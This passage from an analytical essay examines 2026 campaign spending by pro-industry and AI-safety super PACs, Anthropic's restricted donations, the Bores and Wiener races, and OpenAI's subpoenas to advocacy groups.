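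Coalitions are better at blocking a law, as they did with the federal moratorium, than at shaping one. A governor or president deciding what to sign can satisfy some members and leave out the rest. OpenAI did something similar when it reached an agreement with Common Sense Media that other child-safety groups then opposed.

Elections give outsiders more direct leverage over politicians, who need votes and campaign money. A group can reward those who sponsor its bill and oppose those who block it, but the threat is credible only if the group has money to spend on campaigns. By the end of 2025, both sides of the AI debate had formed super PACs.

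### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, launched in August 2025 and wants a federal framework to replace state rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, by collecting a large sum to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections and that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

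Meta gave $45 million to its own political committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states, and $20 million to another it set up for California (Freeman 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). It later added one committee for Republicans and another for Democrats, and began spending in Texas and Illinois (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*).

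On the other side, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the Public First network, which consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs. By 30 June 2026, the nonprofit reported raising more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic.

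The table adds the final spending and results for Congress from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a post-election Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

| Network | Main known backers | Money | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, other technology investors | $140 million committed, at least $54 million spent | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races uncalled |
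| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million given, $25 million later refunded | Mostly state races |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Anthropic employees, undisclosed donors | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |

By late June, groups favouring stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by pro-industry groups, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Transformer's count of official filings. Meta also took money back, which left its total well below the sum it had announced. Its spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

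The win rates are a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, most of whom would have won anyway, and some of them had no record on AI. Its money didn't always buy agreement either. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks mostly withdrew from the general elections after the primaries.

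Technology money did better in California's legislative races, which matter more for this question because states have passed most of the laws. Companies and investors spent at least $50 million there, and at least nine business-backed Democrats won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026). One committee funded mostly by Meta and Google spent $17 million. Meta's California committee spent $2.6 million on five Democrats, three of whom will be new legislators. The labour leader Ada Briceño was ahead in her own polling before special interests spent $9.2 million opposing her and supporting her rival. She blames that money for her defeat. Some of these committees claim not to campaign on any particular issue, so their effect on AI bills won't be clear until the new members vote.

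### Anthropic's gift and what it could buy

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million later that year. It barred the group from using either gift to influence any candidate's election. The company disclosed the restriction on the first gift only after a reporter asked whether it complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Until then, Transformer and other outlets had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements.

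The mistaken assumption probably helped the advocates. Politicians who expected Anthropic to pay for their defence had less reason to fear Leading the Future, and other donors could believe they were joining a serious effort. Transformer concluded that the network might be a "paper tiger", but that looks too harsh given how much the network raised and spent later in the year.

The restriction also has less effect than it seems to. Public First Action could run advertisements praising a congressman's support for AI safeguards as long as it didn't tell people how to vote. A nonprofit of this kind normally has to keep campaign spending below half of its total spending, so each dollar of Anthropic's money that it spends on public education allows it to spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

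Other donors must still have given a lot. If Anthropic supplied $40 million of the $80 million raised by the summer, about $40 million was available for campaigns. Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. Either it raised at least $23 million more after June, or its total includes spending on some of the advertisements that legally count as education.

### The Bores and Wiener races

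Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Micah Lasher led him 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores, and no other candidate had faced that kind of opposition from the group before the primary.

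Bores's loss is weak evidence that industry money defeated him. AI safety super PACs spent more than $19 million on his behalf, over twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher also had at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and endorsements from the retiring congressman and from Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked. Bores was already the underdog when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, with a 10% chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi. By the day before the vote, his chance had risen to 31%, perhaps because the attacks made him better known or because his supporters' money helped.

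In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. His remark suggests a risk for advocates, because voters and politicians who dislike corporate influence may see a campaign linked to Anthropic as another company's attempt to buy an election.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco in November. With just over half the ballots counted, he led Connie Chan 55% to 44%, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, endorsed Chan. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

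Scott Wiener's victory in the San Francisco House race shows that carrying two AI safety bills need not end a political career, even in the city where many AI companies are based. But voters were not choosing between safety rules and the industry. Wiener was well known for his work on housing and LGBTQ rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), and his opponent, Chan, was a progressive with union support.

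The aftermath of the Bores race may matter more than its result to a legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill. Leading the Future had hoped to make an example of Bores, as Fairshake did with Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 when it spent more than $40 million against him. Instead, the attack helped Public First raise $20 million within days. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. Brown won election to the Senate in 2026. An industry super PAC can still make a sponsor's next campaign much more expensive, but the sponsor can now expect well-funded help.

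That help depends partly on a friendly developer. Anthropic was the largest known donor to Public First Action, and its reputation attracted other donors. The electoral money had to come from other sources, which is some evidence of independence, but those sources include Amodei and Anthropic employees, who can give large sums partly because the company has done well. Without Anthropic, the advocates would still have had donors such as the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, whose committee spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. But they would probably have had much less money, and politicians less reason to take their threats seriously.

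### How far outside the advocates are

American law doesn't make nonprofits such as Encode and the Secure AI Project publish the names of their individual donors, so it is hard to tell how much of their money comes from people with a stake in a developer. Such ties are common in the wider AI safety field. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of its largest philanthropic funders, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. A donor with shares in Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules and also gain if those rules suit Anthropic better than its competitors. The R Street Institute, discussing Bruce Yandle's theory, notes that alliances between companies and public-interest groups need not be cynical.

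The same question applies to Public First Action. Transformer calculated in spring 2026 that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. Keeping donors anonymous is awkward for advocates who demand transparency from AI companies. The few people who gave directly to the super PACs, and whose names are therefore public, included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and defended the use of a nonprofit to shield other donors as "pretty standard". Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors, but the network also has a nonprofit that doesn't.

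What a group does when it disagrees with a developer is a better test of whether the developer controls it than financial ties, which don't prove control. The sponsors of SB 1047, including Encode, kept campaigning for provisions that Anthropic wanted removed. In 2026 Anthropic and the safety groups agreed more often, but this was partly because the company had come to support audits and outside evaluations that the groups already wanted. If a group dropped a popular demand as soon as Anthropic objected, that would be much stronger evidence of control.

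OpenAI tried to investigate these ties through the courts. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to Encode and several other nonprofits that had criticised it. Calvin said in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home, in which OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the case to intimidate its critics while SB 53 was before the legislature.

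Jason Kwon of OpenAI gave a different explanation. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Kwon said this raised reasonable questions about who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether a rival was behind the brief, but that doesn't easily explain why it requested messages about a state AI bill, which had little to do with the company's restructuring. Whatever OpenAI intended, the episode showed that small outside groups are vulnerable to legal disputes. A large developer can afford a long one, while a nonprofit with a few staff has to take time and money away from its campaign to respond.

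Developers' employees are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. They know how their companies work, and the companies need their skills, but they don't control company policy and may lose their jobs for speaking out. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might be risking his career by doing so. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign, and AI workers helped fund DREAM NYC, a super PAC that spent $2.5 million supporting him.

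The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donation achieved something that outside groups could not easily have done, since $25 million is almost half of what Leading the Future spent on the midterms. They also did not need to persuade a legislature or a governor. Their influence came from working at a frontier developer, which partly supports the argument for building models, although they used that influence to oppose their own company president's political spending.
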